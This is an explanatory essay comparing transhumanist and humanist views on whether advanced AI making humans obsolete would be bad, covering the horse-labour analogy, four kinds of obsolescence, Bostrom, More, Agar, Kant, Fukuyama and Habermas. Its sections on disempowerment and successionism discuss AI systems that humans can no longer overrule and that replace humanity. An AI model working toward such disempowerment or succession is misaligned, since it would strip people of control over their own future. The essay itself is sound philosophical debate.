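# Would It Be Bad for Advanced AI to Make Humans Obsolete? Transhumanist and Humanist Values Compared

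## What does it mean for humans to become obsolete?

Human obsolescence is the prospect that machines, especially artificial intelligence (AI), will become so much better than people at what people do that nobody needs people any more. Philosophers, economists and technologists disagree about whether this is likely, and at least as much about whether it would be bad. Some look forward to a future in which humans change beyond recognition or give way to artificial successors. Others think a future without a central place for humans would not be worth having. Part of the difficulty is that people are applying to themselves a word, "obsolete", that normally describes tools.

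In the ordinary sense, a thing is obsolete when something else serves its purpose better. A slide rule that still works perfectly is obsolete because a pocket calculator gives the same answers faster. Whether something is obsolete therefore depends on what purpose is meant and whose purpose it is. This is easy to settle for a slide rule, because somebody made it for calculating. Nobody made human beings to do accounts, but a person can still be obsolete *as an accountant*, because whoever wants the accounts done supplies the purpose. To call human beings obsolete in general, someone would first have to say what human beings are for.

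### The working horse

Economists who take the prospect seriously often compare humans to horses. The comparison comes from Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, who noticed how safe horses had once looked. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee retell his argument in a passage that appears in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, noting that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph and the railway spread. Trains replaced long-distance coaches (twenty-nine a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and one in 1833), but they also created work for horses, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. Horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong.

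The internal combustion engine was different because improved versions could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960, fewer than 3 million remained. Csorba (1959), in the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that two-thirds of the farms still working their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. The figures below combine the two studies.

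| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

A worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing at the task where the gap is smallest, which economists call comparative advantage. *Learning more from horse employment history* uses a made-up example to show why this did not keep horses in work. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so ploughing is the horse's comparative advantage. If a farmer has three acres to plough, giving the horse one of them frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But the horse has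 to eat, and if those 10 ton-miles earn less than a day's upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse.

This is puzzling because tractors also made feed cheaper; the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. The most likely explanation is that feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Horses also need shelter and care, and Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year in looking after draft animals, compared with around 1920.

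Horses became obsolete for pulling things, but people still wanted them for riding and sport. A survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* of 2023 puts the number of horses at 6.65 million. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) describes the animal's utilitarian roles as "mostly obsolete" but devotes dozens of pages to racing, competition, riding and therapy. While the plough horse was disappearing, registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s.

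In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht objects to comparing the future of human labour to what happened to horses. He argues that for human labour to go the same way, it would have to fall to zero at every step behind every purchase. For a cup of coffee, that includes the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. This is a useful reminder of how much human work goes into a purchase, but it seems too strict as a test of obsolescence. Horses wouldn't count as obsolete under it either, because racehorses still earn money, even though demand for horse labour collapsed.

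All of these purposes belonged to the farmer or the rider. The horse never had an interest in getting the field ploughed. In 1915, a farm magazine that favoured tractors promised that the machine would lift the heavy burdens from the horse's shoulder and leave it in better spirits, which may have been true for some horses.

### Four different things that could happen

Writers on the future of AI use "obsolete" to mean at least four outcomes, and they often use an argument about one to draw a conclusion about another.

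People are *functionally obsolete* when nobody needs their work or skills any longer because machines do the same things better or more cheaply. In a country where robots did all the paid work and every citizen lived on a share of the proceeds, everyone would be functionally obsolete. They would still be alive and human, though, and they would still be in charge if they elected the government that decided what the robots did.

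*Disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape society, whether or not anyone is otherwise worse off. It can happen without unemployment, since a plough horse in 1900 had as much work as it could do but no say in any decision. Humans would be in a similar position if they had handed their society's budgets, laws and courts to automated systems they could no longer overrule, but went on nursing, building and teaching because the systems still depended on their work.

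With *transformation*, technology changes existing people or their descendants into beings very unlike present humans. Parents might edit their children's genes and add implants over many generations, until their descendants live for centuries and pass memories directly between minds. Those descendants could hold all the jobs and run the government without anyone having been replaced by a machine.

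*Replacement* is the end of the human species, with artificial beings taking its place. It could happen violently, but a peaceful example distinguishes it more clearly from other kinds of obsolescence. Suppose that people freely decide to have no more children and to leave the planet to machines they have built, which are no more capable than they are. The last generation works, votes and stays biologically ordinary until it dies. Humans have no influence over anything after that, but neither unemployment nor loss of control caused their extinction.

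Any one of these can happen alone, but they are connected. People whose labour nobody needs have lost a source of bargaining power, and their votes may also come to carry less weight. The line between transformation and replacement is also blurred. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded the cryonics movement (which freezes bodies in the hope of later revival), wrote in 1972 about storing personalities in electronic data banks. Storing everyone this way would be a transformation if each stored mind is the same person continuing, but a replacement that nobody noticed if it is only a good copy.

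### The schools of thought

Most people who hope for transformation call themselves transhumanists. *Transhumanism* is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of health, lifespan and mind. If this works, it would lead to *posthumans*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as beings with at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can reach.

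*Humanism* is a family of views that ground ethics in the worth, agency and shared life of human beings. These views differ considerably, including over religion. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) identifies some central tenets of the tradition that took the name "humanism" in the nineteenth century: human beings can reason and reflect on themselves, they are free to make their own laws and shape their surroundings, and they are responsible for their own history because no fixed destiny awaits them.

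In universities, *posthumanism* mostly means a criticism of humanism, especially of the idea that humans stand apart from the rest of nature as its masters. It usually doesn't mean the wish to become posthuman, and a posthumanist in this sense may have no interest in brain implants. Farman also describes the political side of this criticism, which is that the supposedly universal "human" long excluded women, because they were supposedly less rational, and excluded colonised and enslaved peoples altogether.

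*Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. Some of its defenders appeal to the direction of evolution. Farman comes close to treating it as part of transhumanism, whose core argument, as he presents it, ends with conscious machines making "fleshy humans obsolete". That description fits a few prominent futurists but fits badly with people who pay to have their bodies frozen, even though Farman himself describes cryonics as the place where the movement gathered. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years need not want a machine to replace them. Farman mentions a distinction between a "carbon-based" transhumanism concerned with improving bodies and a "silicon-based" one concerned with minds in machines, and successionism develops more easily from the second.

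### From Pico to Huxley

Transhumanists and humanists claim many of the same thinkers as forerunners. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote a speech, later known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, in which God tells Adam that he, unlike every other creature, has no fixed nature. Adam may choose to sink to the level of the beasts or rise towards the divine. A humanist can read the speech as praise of human freedom, and a transhumanist can read it as permission to change human nature, though Pico himself meant that people should rise through philosophy and contemplation.

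Three centuries later the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote a history of the progress of the human mind while hiding from the revolutionary government. He argued that nature had set no limit to the improvement of human faculties. In the closing chapter, he expected medicine to keep lengthening life with no assignable limit, though he did not think people would become immortal. He also looked forward to equality between nations and between the sexes. He saw longer lives and fairer laws as parts of one programme that reason would achieve.

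The British biologist Julian Huxley was both a humanist and a transhumanist. He was the first president of the British Humanist Association, and his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" popularized the word (the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used a form of it in 1940). He was also a eugenicist who believed in improving humanity by controlling who has children. This is one reason critics ask who would do the improving. Huxley added evolution to the ideas of Pico and Condorcet. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He meant this largely as inner development, and the essay hardly mentions machines.

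He also wrote in the essay that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, whose destiny is to be "an agent for the rest of the world" in realising its possibilities. Farman notes that this oddly makes humans both the central actors and mere vehicles for something larger. It also specifies what humans could become obsolete for, which the word "obsolete" leaves open. If humanity exists to bring the universe to self-awareness, something else might do that better, and humans could then be obsolete altogether. A humanist who believes that history has no set destination can deny that humans ever had such a role.

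After Huxley, humanism and transhumanism diverged. By 1989 Ettinger was writing of "a discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and transhumanity on the other. The New Atlantis' *Humanism and Transhumanism* accepts that there is a break and deplores it. It argues that earlier humanists wanted to change the world to suit human beings, whereas transhumanists want to change human beings themselves. That may overstate the contrast, given how much Pico and Condorcet already expected people to remake themselves. Max More, the philosopher who defined modern transhumanism in 1990, still counted respect for reason and science among the things it shares with humanism. Both humanists and transhumanists want people to direct their own lives by reason, but they disagree about whether human beings should also be redesigned.

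### What "bad" could mean

A thing has *instrumental value* when it is useful for something else and *final value* when it is worth having for its own sake. A plough horse had instrumental value to a farmer, and perhaps final value too if the farmer kept it after buying a tractor. Obsolescence by itself removes only instrumental value. Anyone who argues that losing humans would not matter because they will be useless is assuming that humans have only instrumental value.

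*Harm*, on the most common philosophical account, is a comparison between two courses of events. An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Write W(E) for how well a person's life goes as a whole if event E happens, and W(not-E) for how well it would have gone without E. Then E harms the person when

W(E) < W(not-E),

and the size of the harm is the difference. A translator who loses a loved profession to a machine may have suffered a harm even if she still lives more comfortably than her grandmother did, because her grandmother's life is not the alternative. If her share of the machine's earnings makes her life better overall than translating would have, this account finds no harm on balance, though she might not agree.

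The definition applies only when there is somebody to compare, which was true of only part of the decline in horses. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and nearly half of those that disappeared in 1956, mostly for dog and cat food. A healthy animal that would otherwise have lived on in a pasture was plainly worse off. But a good part of the decline happened because farmers stopped breeding horses. *Decline of Horses*, an American newspaper item of the 1920s, says that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. The foals that farmers didn't breed were not worse off, because they never existed.

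On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, so foals that were never born do not count. Someone who believes in *impersonal value* thinks an outcome can be better even if it is better for no particular individual. On that view, a world with 20 million fewer horses may be worse if their lives were mostly good, or better if they were mostly miserable in harness. This disagreement matters a great deal for the replacement of humans, especially if the species ends because people stop having children.

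The remaining idea is *moral status*, the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A horse has moral status, but a tractor does not, since nothing that happens to a tractor is good or bad for it. People dispute whether an AI system could have interests of its own, and skill alone would not settle the question. A machine might outperform every person alive and still have no interests, while a newborn baby matters a great deal even though it can do almost nothing.

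## What do transhumanists value?

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that the ways of living open to humans are a small part of what is physically possible, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that some of the others are extremely valuable. People live for seven or eight decades, which is often too short for a scholar or a city planner to finish even one major project. They cannot picture a shape in 200 dimensions, and some old problems of philosophy may remain open because human brains cannot solve them. They have no sonar, and their usual level of happiness seems to depend largely on their genes. A chimpanzee cannot understand what it is like to be human, even if someone explains it, and Bostrom thinks humans may be equally unable to understand what life is like for beings with far greater capacities.

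Nick Bostrom's core transhumanist value is having the opportunity to explore transhuman and posthuman ways of living. He doesn't claim to know what posthuman life would be like, and he holds that anyone who prefers to stay human may do so.

### Wanting what one cannot yet imagine

Bostrom uses a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis to answer the concern that this asks people to give up what they care about for what some other kind of being would care about. On Lewis's theory, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to desire it if you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as you could.

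Bostrom suggests that some posthuman ways of life may already be values for people today, even if people don't know it. Suppose a woman has only heard string quartets over a bad telephone line, and wants neither to hear another nor to acquire the taste. If she would want the taste after hearing one properly, string quartets are already a value for her. The human brain may similarly keep people from appreciating posthuman ways of life. If so, exploring them would serve present human values.

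The argument establishes only a possibility. Nobody can apply Lewis's test to a posthuman way of life, because perfect acquaintance with it might require a posthuman mind. The test could also count against such a life, since someone fully acquainted with living for ten thousand years might be glad not to want it. So Lewis's theory supports exploring posthuman ways of life much better than it supports committing to them in advance, which is perhaps why Bostrom makes the opportunity to explore them the core value.

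### Security, progress and access

Bostrom sets three conditions. The first is global security, which he calls nonnegotiable. Above all, it means avoiding *existential risks*, which he defines as threats that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition does not mention the human species. The second condition is technological progress, since education and philosophy alone will not cure ageing.

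The third is wide access. Bostrom thinks that ideally everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it would be worse if only a tiny elite did. His reasons are fairness, solidarity and self-interest, since wide access improves your own chances. Wide access is also the transhumanist's most natural answer to the charge that the future will cruelly shut people out. To explain why it matters who benefits, he imagines instantly and painlessly killing all humans and replacing them with six billion new people very similar to them. He says this would be plainly wrong because "human beings are not disposable". For similar reasons, he thinks it would be wrong to replace the existing population with posthumans.

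The goal of wide access is also a reason to move quickly. Bostrom notes that about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. At that rate, a year's delay would deprive about 55 million people of that chance, a little under 1 percent of six billion. But speed can conflict with security. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by about one percentage point. A much smaller reduction would be enough if future generations also count.

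Bostrom derives a longer list of values from these conditions. He thinks people should choose for themselves which enhancements to use, if any, and cites the eugenics movement as a reason to distrust collective plans for making better people. He wants peace, research and open debate, because humanity will need wisdom to handle the change. He wants to save lives, so he favours research on ageing and the option of cryonics. He also values the well-being of all sentient beings, whether human, animal or artificial.

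### More's principles and the Declaration

Max More puts less weight on access and more on freedom and growth. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) sets out seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. "Extropy" is his metaphor for a system's intelligence, vitality and drive to improve. None of the seven principles requires that everyone share the benefits. More is wary of coercive political solutions and wants people to improve others only by voluntary means. Bostrom also values individual choice, but he would restrict it where it seriously affected other people, and he sees better surveillance as one way to detect illicit weapons programmes.

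In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More is blunter than Bostrom about the human species. He writes that transhumanists do not regard human nature as having "any claim on our allegiance", since it is one point on an evolutionary path. He bases moral status on qualities such as sentience and personhood, whatever the being is made of. The posthuman future he describes in his principles is still one in which people progress by integrating technology into themselves, even though his view of moral status may seem to invite machine successors.

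*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the most cautious. Its 22 original authors included More and Bostrom, and Humanity+ adopted a revised version in 2009. This version warns that technology could destroy most or all of what people hold valuable, and it asks policymakers to show solidarity with all people and concern for their dignity. It favours wide personal choice about enhancement but never uses the word "posthuman". Someone who hoped only for a long, healthy and recognisably human life could sign it.

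### The reversal test

Many people accept that it may one day be possible to raise human intelligence safely, but still expect that doing so would make the world worse. They fear that smarter people would get bored sooner or invent deadlier weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of this opposition comes from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

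Their evidence that the bias is common includes a study of electricity customers in California. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and researchers offered both the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent kept their unreliable service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

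To check for the bias in the case of intelligence, let G(x) stand for how good the long-term consequences are when average intelligence is at level x, and call the present level p. A critic of enhancement believes that a modest increase d would make things worse:

G(p + d) < G(p).

Bostrom and Ord then ask the critic whether safely *lowering* everyone's intelligence by the same amount would be good. Hardly anyone thinks so, which means that

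G(p − d) < G(p).

The critic must now say that the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and just below it. That would be quite a coincidence, because most points on a curve are not peaks, so the critic needs to explain why the present level is one. If the critic can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Evolution has probably given humans hearts of about the right size. There is less reason to assume the same about intelligence, because conditions have changed (large brains were hard to sustain when food was scarce, and large heads were dangerous before caesarean sections) and because evolution selects for reproduction rather than living well. The cost of a change can also justify leaving things alone. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering buildings, vehicles and clothes for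 no obvious benefit, so Bostrom and Ord accept that someone could reasonably oppose both a taller and a shorter population.

A critic might also object that enhancement is risky, or that, on a person-affecting view, there is no reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord reply that the unknown consequences could be good as well as bad, and that enhancement could benefit people who already exist.

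They add a second thought experiment for readers who still have doubts. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. If it seems absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this, then the higher level of intelligence is worth having, and it is hard to see why it would be worth having only after a poisoning.

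The US President's Council on Bioethics failed the test. In a report, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people already live too long. It said it would not favour shortening lives, but also that it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reasonably ask for an argument that both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he objects to parents controlling their children's traits by genetic means and seems to think that parents already exert too much influence.

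Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. They concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes. A soup that needs a little more salt would not be improved by a kilo of it. Similarly, G could rise for a while above the present level and then fall a long way. The test therefore makes a strong case for moderate enhancement and a much weaker one for becoming posthuman. It barely applies to replacement, because being human is not a quantity that one can raise or lower slightly.

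### Transformed humans or new machines

Posthumans could come about in two ways. Existing people or their descendants could change, or engineers could build artificial minds from scratch that were never human. Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, hoped for something closer to the former. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He concluded that a merge between humans and machines was "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everybody on one team. He was vague about what it would involve, mentioning electrodes in the brain but also close friendship with a chatbot. The alternative he saw was for humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main system, after which it has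 nothing left to do.)

The Nation (2026) contrasts this post with Altman's newer statement that his company wants to build tools to help people, not entities to replace them. The two are consistent if people who have merged with machines are still people.

Émile Torres (2026), a prominent critic of transhumanism, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the difference between transforming humans and building AI from scratch offers little reassurance. According to Torres, many technologists who reject AI successors still want posthumans to take over from the human species, so they disagree with supporters of AI successors only about which kind of human extinction to bring about. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise argues that the outcome Altman considers good would mean the end of humanity. Torres allows that someone could want posthumans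 and ordinary humans to live side by side, but expects the ordinary humans to die out.

Whether this would be a loss depends on how the species ends. Suppose that over several centuries every living person makes a series of small, voluntary changes to themselves, until nobody is biologically human. Palaeontologists call it *pseudoextinction* when a species disappears by evolving into another. In this case the individuals would survive too. If their lives went better than they otherwise would have, the change harmed none of them, and it is hard to see why belonging to a new species should matter to them. There might still be an impersonal loss, as there may be when a language dies out even though all its former speakers are thriving in another.

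Now suppose that only some people change, and they take the land and resources the others need. The others die, which is a terrible harm. It would have been just as bad if another group of ordinary humans had survived elsewhere, because the harm is what happened to the people who died.

Uploading, or storing minds in computers, is the hardest case, because a stored mind may be only a copy. Torres says that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early. If everybody did the same and the results were copies, nobody would have survived, even if the copies were happy. Torres is right that calling something a transformation does not make it safe. But the danger is that individual people would not survive the process, and the survival of the species is not a reliable sign that they would.

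### Agar's objection

People could survive and still lose most of what they cared about. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argues that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it, which gives humans a strong reason to stay human. He does not object to moderate improvements, and in an earlier book he defended parents' right to enhance their children. He objects to radical enhancement, which he describes in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible for people.

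According to Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar's main worry is that there is no evidence posthumans would share any human values, relationships or culture. Bostrom had expected them to go on enjoying quantum physics and chess. Bronstein sides with Agar, noting that few people share chimpanzees' great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Agar also thinks that advocates of radical enhancement should have to show that the bad outcomes are avoidable, and he considers it lazy to accuse critics of status quo bias whenever they raise problems. That criticism seems unfair to Bostrom and Ord when the changes are small, because they gave critics several ways to answer, but Agar has a point about large changes, where their test for the bias is weakest.

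Transhumanists can reply that the change need not be sudden. Bostrom and Ord observe that children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad. Max More imagines synthetic parts gradually replacing someone's neurons while the same mind and personality persist. Bostrom adds that a person can gain a great deal without ceasing to exist, so long as her most important memories, activities and feelings remain. Education, for example, can radically change someone's intellectual life, but nobody regards the graduate as a different person.

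This is a good answer to the fear of dying along the way but a weaker answer to Agar, because people also lose friendships and religious faith gradually, and may not notice when it happens. Growing up is reassuring partly because parents have done it and can tell a child what to expect, but no one can yet do this for posthuman life. Lewis's theory does not settle the matter either. Before the change, a woman is not acquainted with what she would be choosing, and if she is delighted afterwards, the treatment may have caused her delight.

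Bostrom advises people to explore carefully, in small steps, and to learn from one another's experience. This would help a good deal if early explorers could change back, or could at least describe what they had found in terms other people understood. People who agree with Agar could refuse to change. Refusing would protect their own character, but perhaps not their marriages or friendships if everyone they loved had changed.

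### What follows for the four kinds of obsolescence

Nothing on Bostrom's list of values depends on other people needing one's work. A transhumanist could therefore accept functional obsolescence calmly, or welcome it for the free time, provided that everyone shared in the proceeds. Bostrom lists widening inequality among the things that could go wrong.

Disempowerment is harder for transhumanists to accept. Bostrom wants people to have more control over their own lives, and More wants every institution to remain open to criticism and improvement, which would be impossible if humans could no longer overrule the systems that governed them. Permanent disempowerment that stopped any further development would also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. However, More reports that some transhumanists can imagine a superintelligent machine running a world government, or at least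 acting as a local governor.

Transhumanists hope for transformation, if it is voluntary and reasonably safe. Bostrom thinks it should also be open to everyone who wants it.

Bostrom's example of the six billion rules out replacement by killing. A peaceful replacement, in which the last generation freely decides not to have children, violates nobody's right to choose. If the machines they leave behind are no more capable than they were, the replacement does nothing to open up the posthuman realm. If the machines are far more capable and have excellent lives, a transhumanist could approve. Bostrom says that people may favour posthumans over humans as future people if the posthumans' lives would be more worthwhile, and under his definition of existential risk, the end of humanity would not count as a catastrophe if other intelligent life from Earth went on to flourish. But he does not say that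 posthumans must replace humans, and some people can explore the posthuman realm while others remain as they are. His values would require replacement only with a further premise, such as that humans and posthumans could not share a world. Torres believes this, whereas Bostrom wants people to prepare for a time when the species may branch out in several directions.

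## What do humanists value?

Bostrom wants the future to have room for people who would rather stay human. Humanists think such people would be holding on to something important, but they disagree about what it is. Some believe that every person has worth that doesn't depend on being useful. Others want to protect a nature that all people share. Secular humanist organisations care most about freedom, well-being and democratic control. Some philosophers deny that human nature is fixed and value people's ability to keep remaking themselves. Many people hold more than one of these views, although the views lead to different conclusions about obsolescence.

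### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished what has a price, and can be replaced by an equivalent, from what has a dignity, and cannot. He counted animals as things, so on his view a plough horse has only a price, and a tractor that does the same work would be a fair exchange for it.

Kant then applied the distinction to human qualities. Skill and hard work have a *market price* because they meet other people's needs. Wit, imagination and good humour have a *fancy price* because people enjoy them without needing them. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, have dignity. An accountant whose firm replaces her with software may lose the market price of her skill, and if the software also tells better jokes, she may lose the fancy price of her wit. But she can still act morally, for example by keeping a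 promise because she made it, so for Kant she has the same dignity as before.

This leads to Kant's best-known rule, which is to always treat humanity, in yourself or in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. The firm may use the accountant's skills, since she agreed to the job and can leave it, but it may not dispose of her as it would an old adding machine. Killing people to make room for machines would be wrong however productive the machines were, because a being with dignity has no equivalent. This also supports Bostrom's verdict on replacing six billion people with six billion others.

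Comfortable disempowerment would be wrong for a different reason, which is that people would no longer decide for themselves how to be happy. In a 1793 essay, Kant described a government that cared for its subjects as a father does for young children and decided for them how they ought to be happy. He called this the greatest despotism conceivable. He had princes in mind, but a kind and competent machine that ran everything for people's own good would fit his description at least as well.

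The Catholic Church also teaches that a person's worth doesn't depend on usefulness. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about industrial workers and their employers. Leo XIII called it shameful to value people only for their physical strength.

In Catholic teaching, each person has this worth because God created and loves them. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes the dignity that nobody can lose from several kinds that people can. *Social* dignity depends on living conditions, and *existential* dignity on whether someone can live with any peace, joy or hope. This distinction helps explain how functional obsolescence could harm people without reducing their worth. If a translator receives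 a generous income from the machines that replaced her but can see no reason to get up in the morning, her existential dignity has suffered.

Dignity can seem an empty concept without a distinction like Kant's between price and dignity. If nothing that happens to a person can reduce her dignity, it is hard to say what injures it. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that the concept adds nothing in medical ethics to respect for persons and their choices. Kant's defenders can accept much of this, because he did mean a kind of respect. His distinction explains why people owe that respect even to someone who is of no use to them.

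A more serious limitation is that people owe respect to persons who exist, which gives them no obvious reason to create more. If the last generation freely decides to have no children, it treats nobody merely as a means. A Catholic can answer that life is a gift from God and that people are not entitled to end the human race. A secular follower of Kant would need some other reason to object.

### Fukuyama and the human whole

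The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that human nature itself needs protecting. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defines it as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment. He also thinks that if you set aside a person's class, sex, looks and talents, an essential human quality remains that deserves a minimum of respect. He calls this quality *Factor X* and describes it as reason, language, emotion, consciousness and the ability to make moral choices combined in a human whole, rather than any one of them alone.

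Fukuyama's main fear is political. Thomas Jefferson wrote in his last letter that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama asks what would happen to equal rights if biotechnology could breed some people to ride and others to be ridden. He wants governments to regulate biotechnology rather than ban it, allowing treatments for disease but restricting enhancements that would change human nature.

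Fukuyama's definition of human nature makes it difficult to know which changes to restrict. Most people once lost the ability to digest milk as they grew up. Over the last ten thousand years, genes that preserve this ability spread through several populations and changed what was typical of them, but nobody thinks this affected their dignity. So some genetic changes do not affect Factor X, his term for the basis of human dignity. Since Fukuyama declines to identify Factor X with any particular quality, he has no clear way to say which changes would damage it.

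Fukuyama has a better argument that doesn't need Factor X. He argues that good and bad traits are closely connected. People who never felt jealous might never feel love, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. If so, removing an apparent defect might destroy something valuable. This argument could pass the reversal test, because a balance between connected traits could explain why both more and less of one would be worse. But someone would have to show this for each trait, and it seems much more plausible for jealousy than for memory or resistance to cancer.

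Bostrom replied to Fukuyama in 2005 that posthumans could have dignity too, and that giving it to them need not take any away from ordinary humans. People already differ enormously in strength and intelligence without losing equal rights. That is a good answer about what rights people ought to have, but Fukuyama is also predicting how the powerful will act when the differences become much larger. The history of how people with better weapons have treated people with worse ones gives reason to worry.

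### Habermas and the designed child

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a more precise reason to leave human nature alone. He was concerned with parents who choose their children's genes. Suppose a couple pick genes for musical talent, and their daughter grows up wanting to play football. If they had only pushed her towards the violin, she could have argued with them and perhaps eventually rejected what they wanted. But she can't argue with her genes, and her parents' wishes remain part of her body whatever life she chooses.

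Habermas concludes that a genetically designed child may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life or as her parents' equal. Parents usually have power over their children only for a time, but this relationship can never reverse, because she will never be able to design her parents. He thinks people need to see themselves in both ways to take part in morality at all. He would allow genetic treatment of severe disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree to it.

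One objection to Habermas is that nobody chooses their own genes. He can reply that the daughter's difficulty comes from knowing that other people chose her traits with something in mind for her, which is not true of genes inherited by chance. But this makes his argument depend on how designed children would in fact feel, and their feelings might vary widely. Some might be grateful for a good ear and still pursue something other than music. Upbringing may also be as hard to undo as a gene, for example when a child practises the violin for four hours a day.

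Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to only part of what transhumanists want. An adult who alters her own brain is designing herself, so nobody else has imposed a plan on her.

Habermas was writing about genes, but his argument may apply more strongly to artificial successors. A company that builds a mind from scratch chooses far more about it than any parent could about a child, and usually has a commercial purpose for it. If designed children could not see themselves as their makers' equals, artificial minds might have the same trouble, unless they could freely revise their own goals. That would be a reason, for the successors' own sake, to hesitate before building them.

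### Organised secular humanism

Humanists International, the global federation of humanist organisations, sets out its current statement of values in the *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022). The declaration bases morality on "the ability of living things to suffer and flourish", and holds that morality needs no source outside humanity. It affirms the worth and dignity of the individual, and everyone's right to the greatest freedom and fullest development compatible with the rights of others. It also includes a duty of care towards all of humanity, including future generations, "and beyond this to all sentient beings".

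A transhumanist could agree with nearly all of this, and might cite the right to the fullest possible development to support enhancement. They would be most likely to dispute a clause about science. The signatories think science provides the means while "human values must define the ends".

Humanists International applied these ideas to AI in its *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). The federation's members want the benefits of AI to be shared widely rather than enrich a privileged few, and they want democratic control over companies and governments that use it. They ask governments to guard against long-term risks to human survival. They also hope that AI will give people more time for leisure, learning and one another. In a later statement, the federation said that AI raises old questions about what it means to be human, but that the declaration is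 mainly about AI's practical effects on people's lives.

The strictest principle in the Luxembourg text is that AI must never displace human judgment, and that decisions which deeply affect people's lives "must always remain in human hands". This is difficult to follow literally. *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, an essay on Humanist Perspectives, claims that AI systems already match or exceed specialists at reading medical scans. Suppose one of these systems identifies tumours more accurately than any doctor. If a doctor must still make every final decision, and sometimes wrongly overrules the system, patients will die as a result.

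A more sensible version would let people delegate decisions as long as they set the goals, can check the results and can take the decisions back. However, people can lose the ability to check. The same essay compares reading a map with following a phone's directions, and asks what people will lose once they habitually defer to AI about everything. A hospital where nobody can read a scan could formally keep the right to overrule the machine, but that right would be of little use.

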